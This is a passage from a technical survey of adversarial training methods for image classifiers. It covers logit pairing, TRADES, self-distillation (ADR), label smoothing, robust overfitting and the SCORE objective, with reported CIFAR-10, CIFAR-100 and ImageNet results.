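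Virtual adversarial training, a slightly older method, looks for the small perturbation that changes the model's output distribution most, instead of using a random one. It then penalises the resulting KL divergence. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) developed it further. The model's output on the clean image serves as a "virtual" label, so the method can also learn from unlabelled images.

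For a small perturbation $r$ of the clean image, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12 r^{\top} H r$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The worst direction for a perturbation of a given length is therefore the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. Calculating $H$ for a whole image would take too much computation, so Miyato and colleagues started from a random direction, moved a tiny distance along it, and took the gradient of the divergence there as the new direction. Repeating this brings the direction closer to the eigenvector, but one round was enough in practice.

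On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, virtual adversarial training had a test error of 14.9% on clean images, compared with 18.6% for the same penalty with random directions. The aim was to generalise better from few labels, and these figures don't measure robustness to a multi-step attack. The penalty is very similar to the one TRADES later used for robustness.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, applied the idea to ImageNet. They argued that adversarial training leaves out useful information because it trains the model to put a clean image and its attacked copy in the same class, but not to treat them as more alike than two different images from that class. Their method adds a penalty on the squared distance between the logits of the clean image and its attacked copy. This is stricter than distributional agreement, because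 two sets of logits that differ by a constant give the same probabilities.

Under attacks with a budget of 16/255, reported accuracy on ImageNet rose from 3.9% with adversarial training to 27.9% with logit pairing. The attacks took at most ten steps and were targeted, meaning the attacker had to make the model predict one particular wrong class, which is harder than making it predict any wrong class.

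Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy under targeted attack fell to 0.6%, and the model predicted the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of the images. When any mistake counted as a success for the attacker, accuracy was 0.1%.

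Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that the 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released. The test therefore refutes the claim for the released model but doesn't directly measure the models that produced the 27.9%.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found the same pattern more widely. The accuracy of another released model, trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, fell from 31.8% to 3.6% when they attacked it with more and larger steps and 100 random starting points. They also tested a variant that takes less compute because it involves no attack during training and instead pairs the logits of random clean images, usually from different classes. On handwritten digits, its accuracy was 62.4% under the default PGD attack and 4.1% under a stronger one.

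Adding logit pairing to full adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%. Robust accuracy rose more in some other settings, including by about three points on CIFAR-10, but Mosbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models were more robust or adversarial examples were only harder to find.

### Why agreement under a weak attack proves little

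A weak attack underestimates how far the output can change, just as it overestimates robust accuracy. This matters even more when the same attack supplies the training examples. Training can reduce the measured disagreement by making the output flat around each image, but it can reach an equally low penalty by distorting the output so that the attack's gradients no longer help it find perturbations that change the output.

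Logit pairing seems to have made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that it was sometimes bumpier than for an ordinary network. Attacks needed more steps but still succeeded. Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD from 10,000 random points around individual images of digits, and for some images only a few runs found a large loss, so someone who ran the attack once would probably have counted those images as robust.

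The same failure still occurs when researchers train against a single-step attack to save time. Teymourian and colleagues report that accuracy under multi-step PGD can fall to nearly 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy under the single-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. When they varied the step size for a model with this fault, its accuracy was high at 6/255 but much lower at 2/255 in the same direction. The model had learned to resist perturbations of particular sizes but remained vulnerable to smaller ones in between.

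TRADES has held up much better than logit pairing. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered its accuracy only from 56.6% to 56.4%, and its accuracy stayed above 50% under AutoAttack in the comparison by Tack and colleagues. Both methods penalise disagreement, so the penalty alone can't explain the difference. TRADES searches directly for the perturbation that changes the output most, whereas the ImageNet version of logit pairing used targeted attacks in training, which may miss other harmful perturbations.

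### Agreement between two attacked views

Another problem with adversarial training is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images starts falling late in training while it keeps rising on the training images. Tack and colleagues tried to prevent this with a different kind of agreement. They make two versions of each image with random crops, flips and colour changes, attack each version separately, and penalise the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two attacked outputs. They sharpen the outputs with a temperature of 0.5 before comparing them, because adversarially trained models tend to have low confidence.

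The reasoning is that an attack can reveal which wrong class an image is easily mistaken for. In 77% of the successful attacks on the model tested, the wrong answer was the class that had ranked highest among the wrong classes on the clean image. If a picture of a cat is easily mistaken for a dog, the classifier's output should reflect that on both the clean and perturbed versions.

The effect on robustness depended on which outputs were paired. With the same set of image changes throughout, adversarial training alone gave 55.2% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10. Pairing the outputs for the two clean versions raised clean accuracy from 85.4% to 88.0% but lowered accuracy under attack to 53.1%. Pairing the outputs for the two attacked versions raised accuracy under attack to 56.4%.

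The headline gain was much larger, from 44.9% to 56.4%, but the agreement penalty added only 1.2 points of it. Richer image changes alone brought the figure to 55.2%. Stopping training early also captured much of the benefit. Under AutoAttack, the full method improved the final model from 40.4% to 48.6%, but the best model from each run only from 47.6% to 49.1%. For TRADES on the same network, the best model got slightly worse, from 49.3% to 49.0%. Larger networks gained more, about three points with adversarial training. *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) also reports that a consistency penalty reduces robust overfitting. Its self-supervised method can be added to existing forms of adversarial training.

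### When the penalty works against classification

Training can lower a penalty on disagreement by moving the attacked output towards the clean one or the clean output towards the attacked one. Only the first is clearly desirable. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) studied both moves in the network's internal representation, the numbers it computes just before the final scores. They call moving the attacked representation towards the clean one "purification" and the reverse "corruption".

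With a symmetric penalty, the gradients of the penalty and the classification loss pointed in opposing directions for more than 40% of the network's parameters, so a step that improved agreement would tend to make classification worse. The conflict was strong when Waseda and colleagues trained with only the corrupting half of the penalty, which pulls the clean representation toward the attacked one. It eased when they trained with only the purifying half, which pulls the attacked representation toward the clean one. They therefore used a stop-gradient, which treats the clean representation as a constant so that only the attacked one moves. Virtual adversarial training had already treated the clean output as a constant.

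Their second change was to batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages over a batch of images. Clean and attacked images have different averages, so they kept separate averages for each during training. The results for a small network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 show how the two changes interact.

| Training with an internal agreement penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
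|---|---|---|
| Symmetric penalty | 82.9% | 46.5% |
| With stop-gradient | 82.5% | 45.2% |
| With separate normalisation | 84.4% | 48.0% |
| With both | 85.5% | 49.3% |

The stop-gradient largely removed the gradient conflict, but it lowered both clean and robust accuracy when used alone and helped only when combined with separate normalisation. On CIFAR-100, a harder data set with 100 classes, adding the stop-gradient to separate normalisation raised clean accuracy from 62.4% to 67.0% and left AutoAttack accuracy almost unchanged at about 22%. Conflicting gradients therefore seem to explain part of the loss in clean accuracy better than they explain any lack of robustness.

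*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a related conflict between the classification losses on clean and attacked images. In an experiment with handwritten ones and twos, accuracy on both kinds of image was lower when the conflict was greater. But the perturbation budget also varied from 0.05 to 0.3, and a larger budget makes the task harder by itself, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the conflict.

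Waseda and colleagues suggest that the absence of such a conflict helps to explain why some methods succeed by copying their targets from a separate, ordinarily trained network. (A model can also supply soft labels for its own training.)

### Robust Alignment

Wang, Ye and colleagues argue in *Robust Alignment* (April 2026) that the predicted label should stay the same under attack, while the network's internal representation should be free to change with the input. They think forcing different inputs into the same representation makes the decision boundary needlessly complicated and reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

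Wang and colleagues began with an experiment on images close to the decision boundary. A ResNet-18 classified these images correctly, but an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could change its predictions. Weakening the training perturbations for these images had almost no effect on the model's robustness, and a suitable small perturbation improved its clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations for all the other images seriously reduced robustness. A simple explanation for the difference might be that a full-strength attack would succeed on images this close to the boundary however the model was trained, but Wang and colleagues attribute it to perturbations that contain no pattern the model can learn.

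Their formal definition covers every layer of the network. Let $h(x)$ be a layer's representation of the clean image, $x'$ the attacked image and $\Delta = x' - x$. Robust Alignment requires that

$$h(x+\mu\Delta) - h(x) = \mu\,\big(h(x') - h(x)\big)\quad\text{for all } \mu \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

so half the perturbation should produce half the change. A representation that doesn't change at all also satisfies this equation, with zero on both sides. The definition therefore permits internal change but doesn't require it.

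Wang and colleagues train with weaker perturbations for the images near the boundary and add a new penalty. They make two randomly altered versions of an image, attack both, and blend the attacked versions. The penalty trains the model's output on this blend to match its outputs on the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportion. If the blend consists entirely of one version, the penalty trains the model to give the same output on a clean image and its attacked copy. The method therefore relaxes agreement inside the network but still trains the final probabilities to agree.

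They compared it on CIFAR-10 with earlier methods, which they retrained themselves. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.9% | 46.7% | 87.5% | 51.0% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% | 85.4% | 51.9% |
| Agreement between attacked views | 83.4% | 47.7% | 86.9% | 50.8% |
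| Robust Alignment | 83.7% | 47.9% | 87.5% | 51.8% |

Robust Alignment roughly matches TRADES under attack and has two to four points more clean accuracy. On the smaller network, it beats training for agreement between attacked views by 0.2 points under AutoAttack, which is no more than the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, a stronger training recipe from 2023, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.7% to 51.7%.

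Plain adversarial training, which has no agreement term, comes within 1.2 points of the best AutoAttack result on both networks. It trains the model to give attacked images their true labels, and a model that does this well will usually give the clean images the same labels too. An explicit agreement penalty adds about a point of robust accuracy in this comparison. Most of the robustness comes from training on attacked images, which all four methods do.

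## Do robust models behave this way, and can their behaviour guide training?

Plain adversarial training has no term for agreement or calibration, but the networks it produces may have these properties anyway. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, examined one such network, concluded that a robust model "should exhibit good calibration and maintain output consistency" between clean and attacked inputs, and built a training method on that conclusion. The observation and the method need separate tests, because training a model to imitate a property of robust models may not make it more robust.

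### What a robust network's outputs look like

Wu and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with PGD adversarial training. They mainly compared the entropy of the outputs, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and about 2.3 when ten classes share it equally.

They first gave both networks images from CIFAR-100, where most classes are not in CIFAR-10. They expected a well-calibrated network to spread its probability almost evenly over the ten classes it had learned. The ordinary network's outputs had low entropy, so it was confident about images that fit none of its classes. The robust network's outputs had high entropy on average.

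On CIFAR-10 itself, the ordinary network's correct answers had low entropy, but its wrong answers ranged from low to high entropy, and many were as confident as the correct ones. The robust network's mistakes mostly had high entropy, so its confident answers were likely to be correct.

Wu and colleagues then attacked both networks with ten steps of PGD. The ordinary network had low entropy on both clean and attacked images, while the robust one had high entropy on both. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the clean and attacked outputs was often large for the ordinary network but stayed small for the robust one, even when the attack succeeded.

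Low confidence may explain much of that last result. An attack that turns a two-class output from 99% cat into 99% dog produces a divergence of 0.64, close to the maximum, while one that turns 55% cat into 55% dog produces only 0.005, though both flip the label. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the same study fell from 82.5% accuracy to 48.8% under AutoAttack, so at least a third of its labels flipped, even if its probabilities moved little.

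### From a description to a training goal

Wu and colleagues judge calibration from histograms of entropy and report no expected calibration error, even in the appendix, so these comparisons don't measure calibration. Higher entropy on mistakes shows that confidence helps to separate right answers from wrong ones, but this can also be true of a badly calibrated model. The CIFAR-100 test is even further from measuring calibration, because nearly every answer is wrong. A calibrated model would need a confidence near zero, but a ten-class softmax can't give its top answer less than 10%.

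The robust network also had higher entropy on clean photographs. Some of its apparent caution may therefore be a general lack of confidence, which raising the temperature would also produce in an ordinary network. A useful control, which Wu and colleagues did not run, would be to raise the ordinary network's temperature until the two average entropies matched and then repeat the comparisons.

If an attack greatly lowers a network's accuracy, the network also can't have both stable confidence and good calibration on clean and attacked images. When its probabilities hardly move under attack, its mean confidence hardly moves either. Suppose the network whose accuracy fell from 82.5% to 48.8% had a mean confidence of 65% on both kinds of image. Its ECE would then be at least 17% on clean images and at least 16% on attacked ones. A different mean confidence could lower one of these bounds only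 by raising the other.

One small architecture trained on one data set is limited evidence for a general rule, and larger audits exist for both calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images. But even if every robust model had these properties, they could be side effects. Adversarial training supplies images that the network often gets wrong, and cross-entropy is very high for confident mistakes, so confidence falls. Low confidence would then result from the task's difficulty and contribute nothing to robustness.

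Testing this requires changing the property directly and then measuring accuracy under attack. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) takes only the first of these steps. Its method penalises small gaps between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes. It also penalises disagreement between the model's outputs on clean images and on copies with mild noise and blur. On CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 24.6% to 3.1%, and accuracy on corrupted images rose from 20.0% to 24.6%. However, the method targets ordinary image damage, and earlier work on stability training had already shown that agreement under random noise gives almost no protection against PGD.

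### Robust overfitting

Wu and colleagues' training method targets robust overfitting, a fall in robust test accuracy late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this fall is large and common. Ordinary networks can usually keep training without getting worse on test images. An adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 reached its lowest robust error, 43.2%, soon after the first cut in the learning rate. By the end of training the error had risen to 51.4%, although the loss on attacked training images was still falling. The error also rose from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100, and from 44.1% to 50.6% in a rerun of TRADES on CIFAR-10.

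Stopping early was a surprisingly strong remedy. It brought plain adversarial training to 43.2% robust error, level with the 43.4% that TRADES had reported. Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties and several kinds of data augmentation, and none of them alone did much better than stopping early. (They chose the stopping point by looking at test error, which flatters the result a little.)

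One explanation is the labels used in training. For a training target $t$ and an output $q$ on the attacked image, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the score of class $k$ is $q_k - t_k$. An ordinary label is one-hot, with 100% on the true class and 0% on every other class, so the gradient vanishes only when the network gives the true class 100%. Training therefore keeps pushing towards 100% on every attacked image, including those that the network can fit only by memorising them. The attack distorts the image but leaves the label unchanged, and *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) treats this mismatch as a form of label noise.

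Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found direct signs of memorisation. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. A network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when it trained on them, and 0% when it didn't. The 0% is partly due to the selection, since networks kept getting these images wrong. Networks still often classified easy images correctly without training on them.

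Removing the 10,000 hardest of the 50,000 training images raised robust test accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.7%. The hardest images made the network less robust but helped it classify clean inputs, since clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7% without them.

### How annealing self-distillation rectification works

Annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR), the method of Wu and colleagues, replaces the one-hot label with a soft label that comes partly from the network itself. A second copy of the network, the teacher, holds a running average of the weights of the network in training, the student. After each training step, the teacher's new weights are a weighted average of its old weights (99.5%) and the student's (0.5%). The influence of any one step halves about every 140 steps, and one pass through CIFAR-10 takes about 390, so the teacher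 is never far behind the student.

For each clean image, the method divides the teacher's scores by a temperature $\tau$ and turns them into probabilities $P$. The temperature falls during training, from 2.5 to 2 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to 1 on CIFAR-100. Early on, the teacher's ranking of the classes carries little information, and a high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Later, the probabilities contain more information about which classes an image resembles.

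The target mixes the teacher's output with the one-hot label $\mathbf{y}$:

$$t = \lambda_i P + (1-\lambda_i)\,\mathbf{y}.$$

The general mixing weight $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 over training on both data sets, so the teacher counts for more as it improves. But the teacher is sometimes wrong, and each image therefore gets its own weight,

$$\lambda_i = \lambda - (P_{\text{top}} - P_y),$$

where $P_{\text{top}}$ is the teacher's highest probability and $P_y$ the probability it gives to the true class. Negative values become zero. If the teacher is right, the two probabilities are equal and $\lambda_i = \lambda$.

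Suppose there are three classes, the first is the true one, the teacher outputs (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), and $\lambda = 0.8$. The teacher gives the second class 0.2 more probability than the true class, so the weight on its output drops to 0.6. The weighted output is (0.18, 0.30, 0.12), and the one-hot label adds 0.4 to the first class, which makes the target (0.58, 0.30, 0.12). This target gives the true class the highest probability and keeps the information that the image looks somewhat like the second class.

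In this case the true class would have come first even without the correction, at 0.44 against 0.40. Late in training, with $\lambda = 0.95$, the uncorrected target would be about (0.34, 0.48, 0.19), which would train the model towards the wrong class. The corrected target is about (0.48, 0.38, 0.15), which keeps the true class first.

PGD then looks for the perturbation that maximises the cross-entropy between this target and the student's output $q$, and the training step reduces the same quantity. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the loss on an attacked image splits into

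$$(1-\lambda_i)\,(-\log q_y) \;+\; \lambda_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,q) \;+\; \text{a constant}.$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second penalises disagreement between the teacher's output on the clean image and the student's output on the attacked one. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves the same identity for a teacher trained separately. Because ADR's teacher is an average of recent versions of the student, its second term is close to the agreement penalty in TRADES, except that the clean output is softened and held fixed.

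### What ADR gained

Wu and colleagues tested ADR with a ResNet-18 on three data sets. "Best" is the version of the model with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images during training, and "final" is the version at the end of training.

| Data set and training | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | Clean, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 48.81% | 43.19% | 82.52% |
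| CIFAR-10, with ADR | 50.38% | 47.18% | 82.41% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 24.95% | 19.66% | 55.81% |
| CIFAR-100, with ADR | 26.87% | 24.23% | 56.10% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 18.06% | 15.86% | 45.87% |
| Tiny ImageNet, with ADR | 19.46% | 18.83% | 48.19% |

ADR raised robust accuracy by 1.4 to 1.9 points and hardly changed clean accuracy on the two CIFAR sets. The drop in robust accuracy late in training shrank from 5.6 to 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and from 5.3 to 2.6 on CIFAR-100. Adding ADR to TRADES raised robust accuracy by 0.9 to 1.8 points. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, average accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack rose from 52.6% to 54.9%, well beyond the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation below 0.2 points for both methods. ADR needs only one more forward pass per training step, which lengthened an epoch from 81 to 83 seconds.

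However, part of ADR's benefit is available without soft labels. ADR has to compute averaged weights anyway, and using the averaged weights from plain adversarial training as the final model gave 49.93% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, within half a point of ADR. Combining averaging with ADR gave 50.85%. Adding adversarial weight perturbation, which also trains against small harmful changes to the weights, reduced ADR's contribution to 0.46 points on CIFAR-10, though it was still 1.14 points on CIFAR-100. When TRADES used both averaging and weight perturbation, adding ADR lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.25% to 50.59%. Wu and colleagues suggest that ADR has little to add because TRADES already trains on soft targets from the model itself.

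The results also don't show that better calibration caused the gain. Networks trained with ADR had higher entropy than adversarially trained ones, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure the networks' ECE or the divergence between their clean and attacked outputs. ADR's targets are deliberately soft, so a network that matched them might well be underconfident on clean images. With three classes, for example, a temperature of 2 can lower a confidence of 84% to 63%, and mixing in the label at $\lambda = 0.95$ raises it only to 65%.

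### Softening every target equally

Label smoothing is a simpler way to soften targets: it takes a share $\alpha$ of the probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the true class gets 91% and each of the others gets 1%. ADR's soft component approaches the same even spread as its temperature goes to infinity.

Goibert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, reported that smoothing improved robustness against several attacks without extra training computation. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, then tested this claim more stringently. They trained a large network on clean CIFAR-10 images with $\alpha = 0.9$, which gave the true class a target probability of 19% and every other class 9%. The network had 94.7% accuracy on clean images and 74.8% under a 20-step PGD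 attack, compared with 51.2% for an adversarially trained network.

An attack that restarted 20 times from deliberately varied points reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 0.15%, while the adversarially trained network kept 49.1%. Smoothing had only made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find, much as logit pairing had. This is close to direct evidence that soft outputs alone don't produce robustness. ADR looks sound by comparison. Its gains come from training on attacked images as well as soft labels, they hold under AutoAttack, and PGD steps beyond about 16 barely lower its accuracy.

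Within adversarial training, the effect of smoothing depends on which images receive it. Lee and colleagues spread 10% of the target evenly across the classes for some of the CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy rose when these were the hard images and fell when they were the easy ones, so Lee and colleagues propose smoothing each label in proportion to the image's difficulty. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) applied smoothing to extra images whose labels came from another classifier. Smoothing was expected to compensate for wrong labels, but it made robustness worse. ADR's main advantage over a fixed $\alpha$ may be that its teacher softens the labels of different images by different amounts.

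### Learning from a separate robust teacher

In distillation, a student model learns to match the outputs of an already trained teacher. Adversarial distillation trains the student to match a robust teacher's outputs on attacked images. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* found that this can prevent most robust overfitting by itself if the settings are well chosen.

Wu and colleagues compared ADR with four earlier methods that learn from a teacher's outputs, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Plain ADR reached 26.87% under AutoAttack, practically a tie with the best of the four at 26.70%, and its clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower. The 28.50% they list for ADR in this comparison comes from a version that also uses averaged weights and adversarial weight perturbation. ADR's advantage is that it doesn't require training a robust teacher first.

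Lee and Chung (2025) found in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* that a more robust teacher doesn't necessarily produce a more robust student. On CIFAR-10, a teacher with 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack produced a ResNet-18 student with 44.1%, while a teacher with 56.9% produced a student with 52.2%. Two teachers of nearly equal robustness, 64.2% and 63.4%, produced students with 50.9% and 41.1%. The teachers that produced the weaker students were very confident on images attacked to fool the student, and their students overfitted by five to seven points.

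Those teachers differed in other ways too, so Lee and Chung took one that worked well and mixed increasing amounts of the true label into its outputs. This made the targets more confident without changing the teacher. The students' outputs under attack then varied more from one training set to another, and robust overfitting increased. This experiment comes closest, of those discussed here, to isolating the effect of confident targets.

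Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, traced the damage to particular images. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks by six methods and found 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images that every network misclassified at the most robust point in its training. The number was 1,559 for a much larger network, so most of these images are ones the small network can't learn robustly, rather than mislabelled or hopeless ones. Lee and Chung then tried two teachers with each of five distillation methods. Students of the teacher that was confident about such images averaged 40.7% under AutoAttack and lost 7.2 points late in training, while students of the uncertain teacher averaged 50.6% and lost 0.5 points.

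Their mathematical model explains how a good teacher can make a student less robust. The teacher recognises a feature that the student can't represent, so it is correctly confident about certain images. The student can match that confidence only by memorising noise in those images, and an attacker can exploit the memorised noise on new images. Calibrating the teacher would not help, because its confidence is already justified in this account. A useful target has to be uncertain where the student can't learn, even if the teacher is right to be confident there.

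ADR's teacher has the same architecture as its student and should be uncertain about many of the same images. But *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) shows that robust overfitting also affects averaged weights after the learning rate drops. Lee and Chung found that a network distilled from a copy of itself overfits less if the copy comes from its most robust epoch and more if it comes from the end of training. ADR gives its teacher the most influence at the end, which may be why it still loses 3.2 points on CIFAR-10.

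## Should all the probabilities agree, or only the predicted class?

TRADES and related methods penalise any change in a classifier's output, even one that doesn't change the predicted class. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that this is too strict, because the right probabilities differ even between nearby images. If a small change makes a cat look slightly more like a dog, an ideal model would lower the probability of "cat" a little. A model trained to repeat its clean output on every nearby image can't do that, so its probabilities vary less than the true ones.

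### Why the true probabilities are not optimal

Let $p^*(x)$ be the true class probabilities for an input $x$ and $p(x)$ the model's output. Averaged over the data, adversarial training minimises

$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

which compares the output on the perturbed input with the truth at the clean one. Pang and colleagues propose the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), which takes both at the perturbed input:

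$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(x+\delta)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

A model that outputs the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero. Its usual robust error is above zero whenever the true probabilities vary within the perturbation budget, and another model may have a lower robust error.

Suppose there are only two inputs, equally common, at positions 0 and 1 on a line. The budget is 1, so an attacker can move either onto the other. The true probability of "cat" is 90% at position 0 and 60% at position 1. If a model outputs exactly these probabilities, the attacker can swap the inputs, which gives KL divergences of 0.23 and 0.31 that average to a usual robust error of 0.27. A model that answers 75% at both positions has a usual robust error of only 0.06, the lowest possible. The order reverses under SCORE, where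 the true probabilities get 0 and the constant answer gets 0.07.

Both models predict "cat" at both positions, so they have the same accuracy and the same perfect label agreement. The constant model is calibrated, because it is 75% confident and right 75% of the time, but its confidence no longer shows which input is more doubtful.

Pang and colleagues saw the same effect in a small network trained on 60,000 examples from a one-dimensional problem. Training on the usual robust error gave probabilities that differed visibly from the true ones, while training on SCORE nearly recovered them. They also report that SCORE made good use of the data with only six examples. However, SCORE training used the true probabilities at every perturbed point, which nobody has for photographs.

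### How fast the truth varies

To minimise SCORE directly, a training algorithm would need to know how the true probabilities change with the pixels. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this with generative models, but the estimates were too noisy. Their Theorem 1 offers a way round the problem. It replaces the KL divergence with a distance $D$ that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Then

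$$\big|R^D_{\text{usual}} - C^D\big| \;\le\; R^D_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R^D_{\text{usual}} + C^D,$$

$$C^D = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(p^*(x),\,p^*(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The constant $C^D$ measures how far the true probabilities move within the budget, and it doesn't depend on the model. If $C^D$ is close to zero, the two errors are nearly equal and the objection to the usual error is weak.

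In the two-input example, let $D$ be the difference in the probability of "cat". The true probability differs by 0.30 between the two inputs, so $C^D = 0.30$. The true probabilities have a usual error of 0.30 and a SCORE of 0. The constant answer lowers the usual error to 0.15 and has a SCORE of 0.15, which equals the lower bound. Any model with a usual error below 0.30 must have a SCORE above zero.

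The upper bound justifies minimising the usual error early in training, when it is still large. The lower bound suggests stopping before that error gets too small. In another one-dimensional experiment, where the constant was about 0.12, SCORE fell for roughly the first 100 training steps and began to rise once the usual error dropped below the constant. Pang and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of robust overfitting. The match with real networks is loose, because error under attack rose on the test images in the experiments of Rice and colleagues, whereas the usual robust error kept falling in the one-dimensional experiment.

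### Squared error instead of KL divergence

The KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so Theorem 1 doesn't cover it. A second theorem gives a similar bound for increasing convex functions of a distance, such as squared error. Training with plain distances worked poorly, and clean accuracy never exceeded 70% with the sum of absolute differences. Pang and colleagues then replaced the KL divergence with squared error in two training methods, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and averaging the results over five runs.

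| Method | Loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | KL divergence | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| Adversarial training | Squared error | 82.13% | 49.41% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50% | 49.44% |

For TRADES, the swap raised clean accuracy by two points, far more than the variation between runs. It also raised robust accuracy by 0.3 points, which is within that variation. For adversarial training, the swap raised robust accuracy by one point and slightly lowered clean accuracy.

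These results are weak evidence for the objection. TRADES with squared error still penalises every difference between the clean and perturbed outputs, and its loss doesn't include the truth at the perturbed image. A simpler explanation is that squared error is bounded and the KL divergence isn't, so a few images with very large disagreement count for less under squared error. Capping the loss as well gave a further small gain, to 83.75% and 49.57%, which fits this explanation. The learning rates also differed between the two losses.

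Pang and colleagues accept label agreement as a reasonable requirement. They assume that the most probable true class stays the same everywhere within the perturbation budget, so they keep robust accuracy as the test. They think researchers went wrong by replacing this yes-or-no test with a smooth loss, which unreasonably requires all the probabilities to agree.

### Copied labels as noisy labels

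How much the true probabilities change within a realistic budget is an empirical question. Dong, Liu and Shang argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that they change enough for labels copied from clean images to harm training. Suppose an attack lowers the true probability of the labelled class from 100% to 90%. Annotators labelling many such images afresh would choose another class for about 10% of them, so about 10% of the copied labels are wrong, even though each image has changed only slightly.

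They prove a lower bound on this noise that, for small budgets, grows with the budget and with the ambiguity of the clean images. The proof first assumes an attack that follows the gradient of the true probabilities. Real attacks follow the model's gradient, so the result applies to them only to the extent that the model's probabilities resemble the true ones. This resemblance is plausible for an adversarially trained network but not for an ordinary one.

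In a more direct test, Dong, Liu and Shang attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, using an adversarially trained network, and trained a new network on the attacked images in the ordinary way. With an attack budget of 16/255, the new network overfitted strongly. It didn't overfit when trained on the clean images or on images with random noise as large as 80/255, so distortion alone doesn't cause the overfitting. Wrong labels could cause it, but an attack also damages the features that networks rely on, which may leave a network little to learn except by memorising. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, and nobody asked people to label the attacked images.

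On CIFAR-10, replacing the copied labels with softer targets raised the best AutoAttack accuracy from 47.4% to 49.1% and shrank the loss of accuracy late in training from 5.9 points to 0.3. These targets mixed the original label with an adversarially trained network's output on the attacked image, using the temperature and mixing weight that gave the lowest cross-entropy on attacked held-out images. The improvement fits the idea of noisy labels, but it would also fit the idea that confident targets force a network to memorise hard images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that there is still no unified explanation of why softer labels help.

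### When the true class changes

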